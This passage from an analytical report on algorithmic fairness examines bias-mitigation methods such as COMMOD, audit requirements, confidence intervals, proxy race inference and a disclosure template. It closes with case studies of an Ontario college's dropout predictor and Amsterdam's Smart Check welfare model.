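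The method raised the p%-rule from 71.4% to 77.6%, the highest it could reach. Group-specific thresholds reached 78.3% with the same accuracy, and almost 100% with a further accuracy loss of less than 1%.

Lipton and colleagues prove that thresholds should do better. Suppose a bank has decided to accept 45 men and 45 women. It makes the fewest mistakes by accepting the 45 men and the 45 women who are most likely to repay. A method that does not use sex as an input has to infer it from other inputs, so it ranks people partly by how typical their data are of men or women. The proof covers demographic parity, which the experiments by Cruz and Hardt did not, but it assumes that the bank knows everyone's true probability of repaying.

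If the other inputs completely reveal sex, a flexible enough model can infer it and in effect apply a different threshold to each sex. Lipton and colleagues argue that such a model should be no less legally suspect than one that uses sex openly.

This objection counts against the idea that a readable model is enough, but it is also a reason to want one. Anybody who could read the hiring model would notice the weight on hair length. Other substitutes for sex are harder to spot. With a limit on the selection-rate gap, FairCORELS produced a list for Adult that predicts a high income for most professionals aged 36 to 61, but a low income for those in the private sector who work more than 50 hours a week, unless they have large capital gains. The list without a fairness limit has no rule about hours. The new rule may be there because more men than women work such long weeks, but a reader who saw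 only the final list couldn't tell that the rule came from mitigation.

### Can simplicity create inequity?

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, raise a deeper objection. They prove that, under certain conditions, for any simple model of a common kind, some more complex model is both more accurate and fairer. In one of their examples, a college stops reading application essays. Suppose it has 200 applicants, listed here from the strongest combination to the weakest.

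| Grades and essay | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| High grades, strong essay | 45 | 10 |
| High grades, weak essay | 15 | 10 |
| Low grades, strong essay | 20 | 25 |
| Low grades, weak essay | 20 | 55 |

The table meets the two main conditions of the theorem. First, an applicant's merit depends on grades and essay, not on group. Second, stronger combinations of grades and essay have a higher ratio of advantaged applicants to others, rising from about 1 to 3 in the bottom row to 4.5 to 1 in the top row.

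A simple model, in their sense, sorts applicants into cells by fixing some attributes and ignoring the rest, then scores everyone in a cell by the cell's average merit. If the college ignores essays, all 80 applicants with high grades tie, and it fills its 40 places by lottery. On average, it admits 27.5 people with strong essays and 10 people from the disadvantaged group.

Now suppose the college first admits the ten disadvantaged applicants with high grades and strong essays, then draws lots among the other 70 for the remaining 30 places. The averages rise to about 29 people with strong essays and 14 from the disadvantaged group. By the theorem, every simple model can be replaced by a more complex rule that is at least as good on both merit and the disadvantaged group's share for any number of places, and strictly better on both for some number.

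A second theorem is that simplifying a model can create an incentive to discriminate. Among applicants with high grades, 75% of the advantaged group wrote strong essays and 50% of the disadvantaged group did. A college that reads the essays learns nothing more from an applicant's group, but one that simplifies its model by ignoring them can admit stronger students on average by preferring the advantaged group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan see a parallel in a field experiment by Agan and Starr, who found that racial gaps in callbacks from employers grew after laws barred questions about criminal records. One interpretation is that employers used race as a substitute for the missing information.

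The first theorem supports opaque models less than it appears to. The better rule in the example uses group membership, which the college may have no right to use. If the college read every essay and ignored group membership, all 40 places would go to applicants with strong essays, but only about seven would go to disadvantaged applicants, fewer than under the simple rule. Kleinberg and Mullainathan make the same point with their own example. So the theorem guarantees that a better complex rule exists, but a complex model trained for accuracy may well be less fair than the simple one.

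The theorem also leaves open whether the result extends to weighted sums, such as scoring systems. *SoK* (2023), a survey of how fairness, interpretability and privacy interact, discusses the theorem alongside an empirical study that measured complexity by the number of inputs. In that study, the trade-off between fairness and interpretability was complicated and depended on the data.

### An update that people can read

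If a readable model does not show whose decisions changed, a developer can try to make the update itself readable. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes FADE, a 2021 method that edits a biased decision tree to meet a fairness limit. It keeps the new tree as close as possible to the old one, either in structure or in predictions. These aims can conflict, because changing one branch near the top of a tree may reverse thousands of decisions.

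COMMOD is more general because it works with any original model that outputs a probability. In *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates*, Di Gennaro, Laugel and colleagues (2025) designed it to change few decisions and to explain the changes. Two of the four researchers had also worked on FRAME, the framework for comparing change sets.

COMMOD starts from the logit of the old score p, which is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The logit is zero when the score is 50%, positive above that and negative below. COMMOD multiplies it by a factor r(x), which depends on the person's attributes x, and converts the result back into a probability:

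new score = σ(r(x) × logit of old score)

Here σ converts a logit back into a score. Suppose an applicant has a score of 60%, which is a logit of 0.41, and the bank accepts everyone above 50%. If r(x) is 0.5, the new score is 55% and the applicant still gets the loan, but if r(x) is −0.5, the new score is 45% and the bank refuses. A decision therefore changes exactly when r(x) is negative.

To keep r(x) readable, COMMOD builds it from a few "concepts". Each concept is a weighted sum of a small number of inputs, and r(x) is a weighted sum of the concepts. Training balances several goals:

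- The new predictions should be accurate.
- An adversary should be unable to guess the protected attribute from the new scores.
- The factor r(x) should stay close to 1, so that most scores hardly move.
- Each concept should use few inputs, and the concepts should differ from one another.

COMMOD needs the protected attribute only during training, so it is practical for a bank that cannot ask applicants about race. But this also leaves it open to Lipton and colleagues' objection that such methods may harm members of the group they are supposed to help.

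In a two-concept example on the COMPAS data, the p%-rule rose from 60% to 78%, accuracy fell from 66% to 62%, and 8% of predictions changed. So, judging by the recorded outcomes, about 6% of defendants went from a right prediction to a wrong one and 2% from wrong to right. One concept mainly picks out older defendants, and the other a particular category of crime.

The concepts help a reader see where predictions reverse, but not in which direction. If r(x) is negative for a group of older defendants, their ratings switch from high-risk to low-risk or from low-risk to high-risk, and a reader needs the old predictions to know which change applies to whom. The signs of the weights are also confusing, because Di Gennaro and colleagues describe the concept with a weight of +0.41 as contributing to changes, although adding to r(x) would normally make a reversal less likely.

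On COMPAS and data about law students, COMMOD changed fewer predictions than adversarial training and other methods did at similar levels of accuracy and fairness, though the difference was small where the methods had improved fairness only a little.

They also tested how easy the changes were to describe. They trained a shallow decision tree, which checks only a few conditions for each person, to predict whose decision had changed. Such a tree will do badly if the changes are scattered. At every depth they tried, it predicted the changes made by COMMOD better than those made by adversarial training or by FRAPPÉ, another method that adjusts an existing model.

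This is good evidence that COMMOD's changes are concentrated in describable groups of people. The researchers ran no study with users, so we don't know whether a judge or loan officer would understand the concepts. They also tested only two datasets, and the original model in both was a logistic regression, which people can already read. COMMOD replaced it with a product of two weighted sums, which is harder to read. The method would be more valuable with an opaque original model, because r(x) would still determine exactly which decisions change.

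### Describing the change set afterwards

An earlier version of the method used the same formula, but r(x) was a neural network that people could not interpret. In *Post-processing fairness with minimal changes*, Di Gennaro, Laugel and colleagues (2024) therefore trained a decision tree afterwards to describe the people whose predictions had changed. An auditor can do this for any mitigation method, given the applicants' attributes and the decisions of the original and mitigated models.

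Rudin's objection that a post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful applies here, but the auditor knows whose decisions changed and can count the tree's mistakes. The auditor should report what share of the changed decisions the tree finds, and what share of the people it flags had a changed decision. Overall accuracy would be misleading, because if 8% of decisions changed, a tree that labels everyone "unchanged" is 92% accurate but finds none of the changes.

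Like other post-hoc explanations, a tree can also make correct predictions for the wrong reasons. This hardly matters to an auditor deciding which groups to examine, but it is a serious problem for a woman asking why the bank refused her.

Di Gennaro and colleagues trained decision trees to imitate the adjustment that FRAPPÉ makes to each score, then used the trees in place of the adjustment. The p%-rule became much worse, whatever the depth of the tree, because the trees had missed part of what made the method work.

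In *Explaining knock-on effects of bias mitigation*, Nizhnichenkov, Nair and colleagues (2023) tried to describe the people harmed by seven mitigation methods. They used the Adult and Bank datasets and a synthetic recruitment dataset of 4,000 people. They sorted people by whether mitigation had improved, worsened or not changed their treatment, and trained a decision tree to predict each person's group. They concluded that under every method, some people were harmed solely because of the mitigation.

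Their data do not support that conclusion, because the researchers compared the mitigated predictions with the recorded outcomes, not with the original model's predictions. On Adult, the original model was already wrong about nearly 16% of people, so many of those counted as harmed by mitigation may have received the same wrong prediction before it. By this test, any model that wrongly rejects someone has a harmed group, even without mitigation.

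The trees were not very informative either. For Learning Fair Representations on Adult, the tree was right about 80.7% of people, exactly the share whose treatment had supposedly not changed, so it probably labelled almost everyone "unchanged". Nizhnichenkov and colleagues also report figures they call precision, which make more sense as the share of each group that the tree found. For the harmed groups, these range from 0% to 34%. The 34% comes from the recruitment data, where one rule picks out rugby players with no foreign languages, a bachelor's degree and a grade between 55 and 68 who applied to company C. A rule that specific, based on so few people, may well reflect chance.

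For some methods, a formula can replace the tree. *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2026) studies systems that target people according to how much an intervention is likely to affect them. It derives a formula for the probability that removing a group bias will reverse the decision about a given person. The probability depends on the size of the correction, how far the person's prediction is from the cutoff, the cutoff itself, and how much people's responses vary for reasons the model does not capture. An organisation could use such a formula to estimate whose decisions might change before it applies the correction.

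An organisation can also manipulate a post-hoc explanation so that the model looks fairer than it is, as Aïvodji and colleagues point out.

### Is changing as little as possible a good aim?

In both papers, Di Gennaro and colleagues treat a small change set as an advantage in itself. The 2025 paper argues that organisations spend heavily on having experts validate a model, and that a very different model would need validating again. It adds that inconsistent decisions can damage trust, citing a study of weather forecasts. The 2024 paper gives the example of insurance prices, which experts adjust so they can justify them to customers. Most of the researchers work for the insurer AXA, so they probably know this problem first-hand.

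Their argument is sound if the experts were right to approve the old model, but if that model was badly wrong, keeping its decisions preserves its mistakes. In the earlier lending example, the bank accepts 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. Suppose biased records are the only reason it refuses another 30 women. Accepting 18 of them brings the p%-rule to 80%, and a method that minimises changes can stop there. The small number of changes then looks like an advantage, even though the other 12 women still have no loan.

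Keeping the number of changes small can also encourage levelling down. Di Gennaro and colleagues prove that, for a limited number of changes, the p%-rule rises most if all the changes go in the same direction, either accepting more of the disadvantaged group or rejecting more of the other. If there are 100 applicants of each sex and the bank accepts 60% of men and 30% of women, accepting ten more women raises the ratio to 67%, whereas rejecting ten men raises it to only 60%. But if 50 men and 200 women apply and the acceptance rates are the same, the bank can equalise them by rejecting 15 men or by accepting 60 more women. Rejecting the men takes fewer changes but helps nobody. The proof ignores accuracy, which COMMOD also takes into account, so COMMOD would not necessarily produce this solution.

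*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) objects more broadly to reducing a measured gap without asking what caused it. Discussing the hair-length example, it warns that using such a model could create incentives that worsen the injustice the model was meant to correct. A method that makes the fewest changes is open to the same objection, since it can be used without explaining why the old decisions were unequal.

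Reporting the size of the change set is therefore more useful than minimising it. A bank that trusts its old model can reasonably ask a developer to justify every reversed decision, but one that has found bias in its records should correct them and retrain first, even if that changes a third of its decisions.

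## What does an auditor need to check a mitigation claim?

A bank that says it has made its lending model fairer may be claiming any of three things:

- The mitigated model meets a fairness threshold, such as a p%-rule of at least 80%.
- The mitigation caused the improvement.
- The mitigation did no group unacceptable harm.

Any of these can be true while the others are false, and an auditor needs different materials to check each one.

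| Material | Meets a threshold | Mitigation caused the improvement | No unacceptable harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitigated model's decisions | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Original model's decisions on the same people | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| Protected attributes | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Recorded outcomes | For error rates only | For error rates only | Needed |
| Training procedure | Not needed | Needed | Not needed |
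| Record of choices and discarded versions | To rule out a lucky pick | To rule out a lucky pick | To see whether a less harmful version existed |

The easiest claim to check is that a model meets a fairness threshold, but meeting one can mean very little. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) trained a neural network on the Adult dataset, then used exponentiated gradient reduction to bring it closer to demographic parity. The gap between men's and women's selection rates fell from 17.2 to 0.4 percentage points, well within the researchers' limit of 5, but the gap in true positive rates grew from 7.5 to 32.3 points. A company could truthfully report that such a model had passed the demographic parity test without mentioning that the other gap had grown.

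To show that mitigation caused an improvement, an auditor needs a model that differs from the mitigated one only in lacking the mitigation. Suppose a bank's old model had a gap of 10 points between groups, and retraining on this year's applications with a mitigation method reduced it to 6. If the auditor retrains on the same applications without the method and gets a gap of 7, the method accounts for only one point of the four-point reduction.

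The auditor also needs to know how many versions the bank tried, because the one it reported may have looked fair by chance. Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, trained four types of model to reduce the gap between men's and women's selection rates in Boston mortgage data, using ten random splits. Logistic regression was the least fair on average, with a gap of 20.1 points, about twice that of the others. Yet on one split its gap was only 6.7 points, the smallest of the four, so anyone who saw only that split would have picked the model that was least fair on average.

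An auditor can't determine from statistics alone whether a harm is unacceptable. They can count the creditworthy men whom the bank now refuses, but someone still has to judge whether the gain to women justifies those refusals. That judgment also depends on the versions the bank discarded, because the refusals are much harder to defend if one of those versions helped women just as much and refused fewer creditworthy men.

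### How certain is a small improvement?

Suppose the test data include 50 minority applicants who would repay a loan. The original model accepts 33 of them and the mitigated model accepts 37, so their true positive rate rises by 8 points, from 66% to 74%. Five of these applicants gain a loan and one loses a loan.

The standard error measures how much the 8-point figure would typically vary if the bank had tested other applicants of the same kind. With b people gaining, c losing and n people in total, it is

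√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(5 + 1 − 16/50) / 50 = 4.8 points

An auditor who knows only the two acceptance rates cannot use this formula. The usual fallback treats the rates as if they came from two separate groups of 50 people:

√(0.66 × 0.34/50 + 0.74 × 0.26/50) = 9.1 points

The paired figure is smaller because 44 of the 50 people get the same decision from both models. Differences between stronger and weaker applicants affect both rates alike, so they largely cancel out.

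Even with paired data, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from about −1 to 17 points, so the true effect could be zero. The interval is only approximate because so few decisions changed, but an exact calculation also leaves open the possibility of no effect. If each changed decision were equally likely to go in either direction, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur 22% of the time. If an auditor has only the two rates, the interval is almost twice as wide, from about −10 to 26 points.

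Knowing how each person's decision changed therefore makes an audit more precise without extra applicants. If the same proportions held in a larger sample, the paired interval would exclude zero with about 70 applicants, whereas the auditor with only the rates would need about 250. The advantage is greatest when the mitigation changes few decisions.

For this check, the bank can supply four counts instead of individual records: 32 applicants accepted by both models, 12 refused by both, five accepted only after mitigation, and one accepted only before it. To check whether the gap between groups narrowed, the auditor needs the same four counts for the majority group. The uncertainty in that group's results adds to the total uncertainty about the change in the gap.

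Both standard errors describe one original model and one mitigated model, so they don't account for retraining. Krco and colleagues found that some methods change decisions for quite different people each time they run. If the bank retrains every year, an auditor should also measure how much the results vary between runs, for example with self-consistency.

### What if protected attributes are missing?

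Comparing groups is harder without data on protected attributes, so auditors and companies often infer race from other information. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and others involved in US lending. It reports that lenders routinely infer race because, outside mortgages, they seldom have data that customers reported themselves.

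The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines a person's surname and address. Suppose 40% of the people with an applicant's surname are black and 60% are white. Suppose also that a black person is three times as likely as a white person to live in the applicant's area. The method estimates the probability that the applicant is black as

0.4 × 3 / (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1) = 67%

It assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race, which is doubtful because relatives often share a surname and live near one another.

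*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) shows that fairly accurate guesses about people's race can still distort a measured gap between groups. For example, a bank might accept 60% of white applicants and 40% of black applicants. If 20% of the applicants an auditor labels black are really white, and 5% of those labelled white are really black, the auditor will measure acceptance rates of 44% for black applicants and 59% for white applicants, a gap of 15 points instead of 20.

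This calculation assumes that labelling errors are unrelated to the bank's decisions, which is often false. The method tends to mislabel black people who live in mostly white areas. If those areas are also richer and the bank accepts more people from them, the applicants still labelled black are the ones it accepts least often, so the gap looks too large. Xin and colleagues compared inferred race with North Carolina voters' self-reported race, using car insurance premiums for each voter's area. They found that using inferred race could shrink or inflate the estimated differences.

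Reporting a range is more honest than reporting a single figure. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) proves that surnames and addresses generally cannot determine a gap exactly, and shows how to calculate every value consistent with the data. Suppose 50 black and 50 white people with the same surname apply from one area, and the bank accepts 60 of the 100. It might have accepted all the white applicants and ten of the black ones, or the reverse, so the gap could be as large as 80 points in either direction. The range narrows as surname and address reveal more about race. If the whole range is above the permitted gap, the auditor can report a violation, but if only part of it is, the audit is inconclusive.

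The change set can help because a group's acceptance rate moves only when decisions about its members change. If a bank changed 300 of 10,000 decisions, the auditor could ask just those 300 people for their race. Knowing roughly how large each group is, the auditor could then estimate how far the gap in acceptance rates moved. Some people would decline to answer, and the auditor would still not know how large the gap was originally.

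Missing attributes can also affect which mitigation method a company chooses. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, compared ordinary training with four mitigation methods on American census data, using fixed rules to pick the best. When Tomar hid the race and sex of some or all of the people from the methods, the chosen method changed in 37.3% of comparisons. However, it changed in 53.8% of comparisons when Tomar kept all the labels and reran the audit with another random seed.

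The two percentages are not strictly comparable because the reruns also drew a different sample of people, and rerunning on the same people might have changed the choice less often. The experiment still suggests that incomplete labels affect the choice of method less than one might fear, partly because that choice is unstable anyway. A bigger limitation is that Tomar always had complete labels when scoring the methods, so the experiment does not show that an auditor can measure a gap reliably with incomplete labels.

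Hiding every label changed the choice of method in 43.7% of comparisons after Tomar treated identical models as one. The figure was 60.2% before that correction, which made hiding every label seem more damaging. Without labels, reweighting gives everyone the same weight and reproduces the ordinary model exactly, and another of the methods also reproduces it. Tomar's program broke such ties alphabetically and counted the new name as a new choice. A company that reports a change of method should therefore check that the predictions changed too.

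### How much access is enough?

Many outside auditors have only black-box access, meaning they can send a model test cases and observe the outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should have at least this much access, because the outputs are direct evidence of how the system behaves. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues for adding white-box access to the model's internal workings and "outside-the-box" access to documentation, code, data and the developer's own test results.

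Documentation is usually more useful for checking a mitigation claim than access to the model's internal workings. An auditor can test a threshold by querying the mitigated model, and can find the change set by querying both models if the bank has kept the old one. But the auditor needs documentation to learn which versions the bank discarded, because neither querying the models nor reading a neural network's weights will reveal this.

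An auditor can also run out of queries before the answer is clear. In the audits that Pitsiorlas and colleagues simulated, the auditor checks one person at a time and looks for a gap of more than 5 points. After each query, the auditor compares how likely the data would be if the gap were above that limit with how likely they would be if it were within the limit. The audit ends with a violation if the data are about 16 times as likely under the first explanation, and with a pass if they are about five times as likely under the second. If neither happens within 4,000 queries, or before the auditor runs out of people, the audit is inconclusive.

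The table shows averages over 20 runs for models without mitigation. The last column is for auditors who see each person's logit instead of only the decision.

| Data and measure | True gap (points) | Queries, decisions only | Inconclusive, decisions only | Queries, logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California census, selection rates | 9.2 | 2,349 | 25% | 708 |
| Adult, selection rates | 17.2 | 191 | 0% | 77 |
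| California census, true positive rates | 2.0 | 2,711 | 30% | 3,329 |
| Adult, true positive rates | 7.5 | 2,751 | 80% | 2,512 |

Audits find large gaps quickly but take longer to confirm gaps near the limit. On the Adult dataset, four in five audits failed to establish that a true positive rate gap of 7.5 points exceeded the 5-point limit. True positive rates are harder to audit partly because they are calculated from fewer people.

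In the first row, the audits with access to logits used two-thirds fewer queries, but the two counts aren't directly comparable. The logit audits test whether the groups' average logits differ by more than a separate limit that the researchers chose, rather than testing the gap in decisions. A different limit would have required a different number of queries.

An auditor who receives data from the organisation has other difficulties. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending in Georgia and the other public health insurance in New York, then degraded the data in ways that auditors commonly encounter.

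- Samples of fewer than about 1,000 people gave unreliable estimates.
- Removing minor inputs before querying the model did little harm, but removing an important one could hide a large gap.
- Synthetic data, which are artificial records that imitate real ones, made gaps look smaller than they were. One generator made every model look fair.
- Tables of totals with a little random noise, added to protect privacy, usually gave accurate group rates.

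The large gaps came from reassigning people's race according to the model's predictions. Anything that disturbs those predictions will tend to shrink the gap, so the damage might be smaller in real data. The results are still a good reason to refuse synthetic records for a fairness audit.

An organisation that controls an auditor's access can also influence what the auditor sees.

### A reporting template

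The template below covers all three claims. A bank could complete most of it from files it already has.

| Item | What the bank reports | Failure it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Data version and treatment | Source and dates of the records, the inputs, any exclusions or merged groups, and how the bank obtained or inferred protected attributes | An improvement that depends on leaving people out |
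| Metrics fixed in advance | A dated statement of the fairness measures, their limits and the loss of accuracy the bank will accept | A measure chosen because the model passed it |
| Rates by group, before and after | Selection, true positive and false positive rates, with group sizes and confidence intervals | Levelling down |
| Size and direction of changes | For each group, the numbers accepted by both models, refused by both, newly accepted and newly refused | Many gains and losses that cancel out in the rates |
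| Small subgroups | The same figures for combinations such as older women, and a list of groups too small to assess | Harm hidden by an average |
| Spread over repeated training | Results from several runs with mitigation and several without | A lucky run |
| Rejected alternatives | How many versions the bank tried, how it produced them, their scores, and why it rejected them | Harm that the bank could have avoided |

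The first item would show, for example, whether a bank had dropped or merged small racial groups, as most of the COMPAS studies surveyed by Simson and colleagues did.

The auditor needs the second item because an unchanged model can get very different scores from different evaluations, as in the multiverse analysis by Simson and colleagues. A regulator could go further and test the model on a confidential set of applicants, as *D-Hacking* suggests by analogy with regulators' stress tests of banks. The regulator would have to update the set regularly, since developers can gradually fit their models even to a hidden test.

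The same statement should include how much accuracy the company will give up, because companies tend to decide this case by case. Some people whom Black and colleagues interviewed for the lending study said their companies would accept no loss. One described modellers who would reject an alternative scoring 0.49 on a performance measure because the original scored 0.50. The same person pointed out that companies may let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it, and asked why they would not accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity. Stating a limit beforehand would at least make this inconsistency visible.

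Figures for small subgroups are easy to misread without repeated runs. Tomar looked at cases in which group-specific thresholds had narrowed a race or sex gap by at least one point. In 94.2% of them, either the gap between groups defined by both race and sex widened, or accuracy fell for the worst-served of those groups. But at least one of these also happened in 55.0% of cases when Tomar compared two ordinary models that differed only in their random seed. Most of the threshold models had also lost too much accuracy for anyone to adopt them. In only 1.7% of cases did accuracy stay within a point of the ordinary model's, and 61.7% of those showed a wider gap or lower accuracy for the worst-served group, which is not clearly higher than 55.0%.

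Tomar attributes the damage to levelling down because accuracy fell by 13.3 points for both the whole population and the worst-served group. That pattern suggests levelling down, but accuracy can also fall because a model accepts more people who don't qualify. The thresholds were also set to maximise balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to positive and negative cases and fell by 5.7 and 3.2 points respectively. The selection rates and change counts in the template would show whether people had lost favourable decisions.

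Tomar proposes a disclosure standard of nine items, several of which overlap with this template. Its most useful requirement is to report the effects of missing labels alongside the variation from an ordinary rerun. The standard does not require reporting how many people received a different decision, and Tomar has not yet tested it with the regulators and other officials who would read such reports.

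Rejected alternatives are worth reporting because similar models can differ a good deal in fairness. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), retrained models often varied much more in selection-rate gaps than in accuracy. Each model was trained on only a small part of the data, which probably increased the variation, but the finding suggests that retraining alone can sometimes produce a fairer model.

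The bank should also describe how it searched, since "we found no better alternative" may only mean that it barely looked. Most participants in the lending study said their companies mainly removed one input at a time and retrained. A few described generating thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest of those within 1% or 2% of the best performance. Outsiders may be able to challenge a weak search with a method from *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) for proving that a less discriminatory model existed. The method is designed for people with little data and little access to the company's system.

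### Privacy and trade secrets

The template contains no individual records, but small counts can still identify people. If exactly one woman over 60 in a small town lost her credit line, her neighbours might work out who she is. Adding random noise gives some protection, and Zaccour and colleagues found that it distorted group rates very little. It can distort counts of changed decisions far more. At a privacy setting that worked well with samples of 1,000 people, the noise alters each count by two people on average. That would barely change an acceptance rate for 500 women, but five gains and one loss could be reported as three of each. It would be better to publish only the larger counts and give the auditor the exact figures in confidence.

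Trade secrecy is a weak reason to withhold the rates and the change counts, which reveal very little about how a model works. Competitors might learn something from the bank's acceptance and default rates, but they could not rebuild the model from them. The bank has a better reason to keep its inputs, training procedure and rejected designs out of the public report. An auditor could inspect these under a confidentiality agreement.

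Companies may also worry that the record will be used against them. One lawyer in the lending study said that testing for discrimination when the law doesn't require it could add to a company's legal risk. This is only one person's opinion, but it supports the liability explanation more directly than the interviews about fairness toolkits did.

US lenders already give regulators much of this information in confidence. According to Black and colleagues, when a model has unequal effects, lenders often write a memo that describes the model, the test results, any fairer alternatives they found, and why they adopted or rejected them. Confidentiality may encourage lenders to be candid, but it also prevents outsiders from seeing what regulators accept and can keep weak methods in use. Lenders could reduce that problem by publishing the number of alternatives they tried and the range of their scores,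 while keeping the designs private.

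## What have deployed systems and disclosure rules revealed?

Outsiders rarely see what a mitigation method did in a working system. Amsterdam and Meta have each let them see some of the effects. A study of an Ontario college comes close to a third case, but although it used real student records, the researchers tested the methods on their own copy of the college's system.

### Six adjustments at an Ontario college

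In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested what a college can do about unequal results from predictive software it has bought. The software predicts which new students will fail to complete their programmes, so that advisers can contact them early. Staff receive the predictions but can see little of how the software makes them and cannot change the model.

The researchers trained a replica on half of 168,550 records of students entering their first semester. They used boosted decision trees because the college's software had also selected a tree-based model. They then treated the replica as a black box and adjusted only its outputs, using a quarter of the records to set up six methods and the last quarter, 42,138 students, to test them.

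- GetFair chooses one new cutoff for everybody.
- Decoupled classifiers adjust the scores of each group separately.
- Reject option classification (ROC) reverses uncertain predictions to favour one group.
- Modification with bias scores (MBS) reverses the predictions it estimates to be most biased.
- Individual and group debiasing (IGD) uses a second model to estimate whether a prediction would differ if the student belonged to another group, then corrects some of those predictions.
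- Group-balanced conformal prediction (GBCP) gives each group its own cutoff, so that the system predicts success for half of each group.

The favourable prediction is that a student will succeed, so no adviser calls. The system can err by missing a struggling student or by flagging one who would have managed alone. The table shows results when the methods tried to equalise the treatment of domestic and international students. "Missed" is the share of unsuccessful students whom the system did not flag.

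| Method | Predictions changed | Flagged: domestic / international | Missed: domestic / international |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 24.4% / 8.4% | 43.8% / 56.3% |
| GetFair | 942 | 20.6% / 8.4% | 49.9% / 56.4% |
| Decoupled classifiers | 0 | 24.4% / 8.4% | 43.8% / 56.3% |
| ROC | 1,141 | 28.7% / 7.9% | 38.4% / 58.2% |
| MBS | 76 | 24.4% / 8.8% | 43.8% / 55.1% |
| IGD | 706 | 24.4% / 4.4% | 43.8% / 77.3% |
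| GBCP | 15,485 | 53.0% / 56.4% | 16.4% / 8.7% |

ROC and IGD widened the gap they were meant to close. Both programs treated international students as the disadvantaged group because they were the smaller group, although the original model already predicted success for 92% of them and only 76% of domestic students. All 706 of IGD's changes removed a flag from an international student. The published rates imply that about 580 of those students were later unsuccessful.

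McConvey and colleagues describe international students as already advantaged, but that is true only if being predicted to succeed is a benefit. The original model also missed more of the international students who were struggling, and IGD made this problem worse.

The researchers reran both methods with "disadvantaged" redefined as the group with fewer favourable predictions. ROC then narrowed the gap in favourable predictions from about 16 points to 8.6, but it missed 49.9% of struggling domestic students instead of 43.8%. IGD changed no predictions. The researchers had written their own code for all six methods and heavily adapted some of them, so the error is evidence of what a careless default can do, not of how the methods work as originally published. A college could catch such an error without access to the model, because it would have both sets of predictions and could count the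 students who had lost a flag.

MBS looked far better when the researchers applied it to gender. The original model correctly classified 96.6% of successful women and 93.1% of successful men, and MBS raised both figures above 99% by removing flags. But the share of struggling students it missed rose from 56% to 84% among women and from 41% to 73% among men. By the published rates, roughly 3,400 of the 4,842 students whose prediction changed were struggling students who lost their flag. The gap between women and men in missed students still narrowed, from 15.5 to 10.3 points, so a report that gave only the gaps would have shown progress on both kinds of error. For the students who most needed a call, this was levelling down, because the gap narrowed while both groups fared worse. McConvey and colleagues use the term "fairness theatre" for this pattern, in which the scores on a dashboard converge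 while the errors that affect people stay the same or get worse.

The researchers' verdict on GBCP seems too harsh. It missed far fewer struggling students than any other method, and for gender it nearly equalised the two groups' rates of missed students, at about 12%. They object that it flags half of all students, which would give each of 15 advisers about 100 people to contact from an intake of 3,000. But they chose the 50% target themselves. The original model flags about 18% of students, so a target of 82% favourable predictions would have kept the caseload the same. Separate cutoffs did well in the experiments by Cruz and Hardt, and this study doesn't show how they would perform with a caseload the college could handle.

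None of the methods reliably helped the smallest group, students whose gender the college recorded as neither male nor female or did not record at all. The dataset included 154 of these students, 42 of them in the test data. Only about 18 of the 42 were successful, so changing the prediction for one of those 18 moves the group's true positive rate by more than five percentage points.

These findings come from one college and simulated restrictions, and no adviser acted on the adjusted predictions. McConvey and colleagues had no figures on the live system's predictions, so they cannot say how closely the replica resembles it, and they do not expect the exact error rates to carry over. The college's definition of failure is also crude because it includes students who transferred elsewhere.

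### Amsterdam's welfare model

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model that would decide which welfare applications investigators should examine, and it later put a bias-mitigated version into use. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, so a wrong flag is serious. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, requested the documents and code in January 2023, and the city handed them over immediately.

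Smart Check was an Explainable Boosting Machine, one of the interpretable models described earlier. It used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and none of them stated gender or nationality. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations.

The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged. This measure made the original model look less unequal than another would have. In one set of figures that Lighthouse Reports published, the model wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch applicants, so the non-Dutch rate was 29% higher. Among only the applicants who did not warrant investigation, it flagged 43.9% of the non-Dutch and 25.9% of the Dutch, so the non-Dutch rate was 70% higher.

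To reduce the bias, the city reweighted the training data, much as in the hiring example from Kamiran and Calders. It gave less weight to applicants with a non-Western nationality who had warranted investigation and more weight to those who had not, and it did the opposite for Western applicants. It first tested the model on earlier applications, with no consequences for anyone, and then ran a live pilot in 2023.

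| Stage | Nationality | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers, without a model | Dutch applicants more often wrongly flagged | Women more often |
| Original model, test | Non-Dutch 30% more often; non-Western almost twice as often as Western | Men 14% more often |
| Reweighted model, test | Western and non-Western almost equal | Men still more often |
| Reweighted model, pilot | Dutch applicants more often | Women 22% more often |

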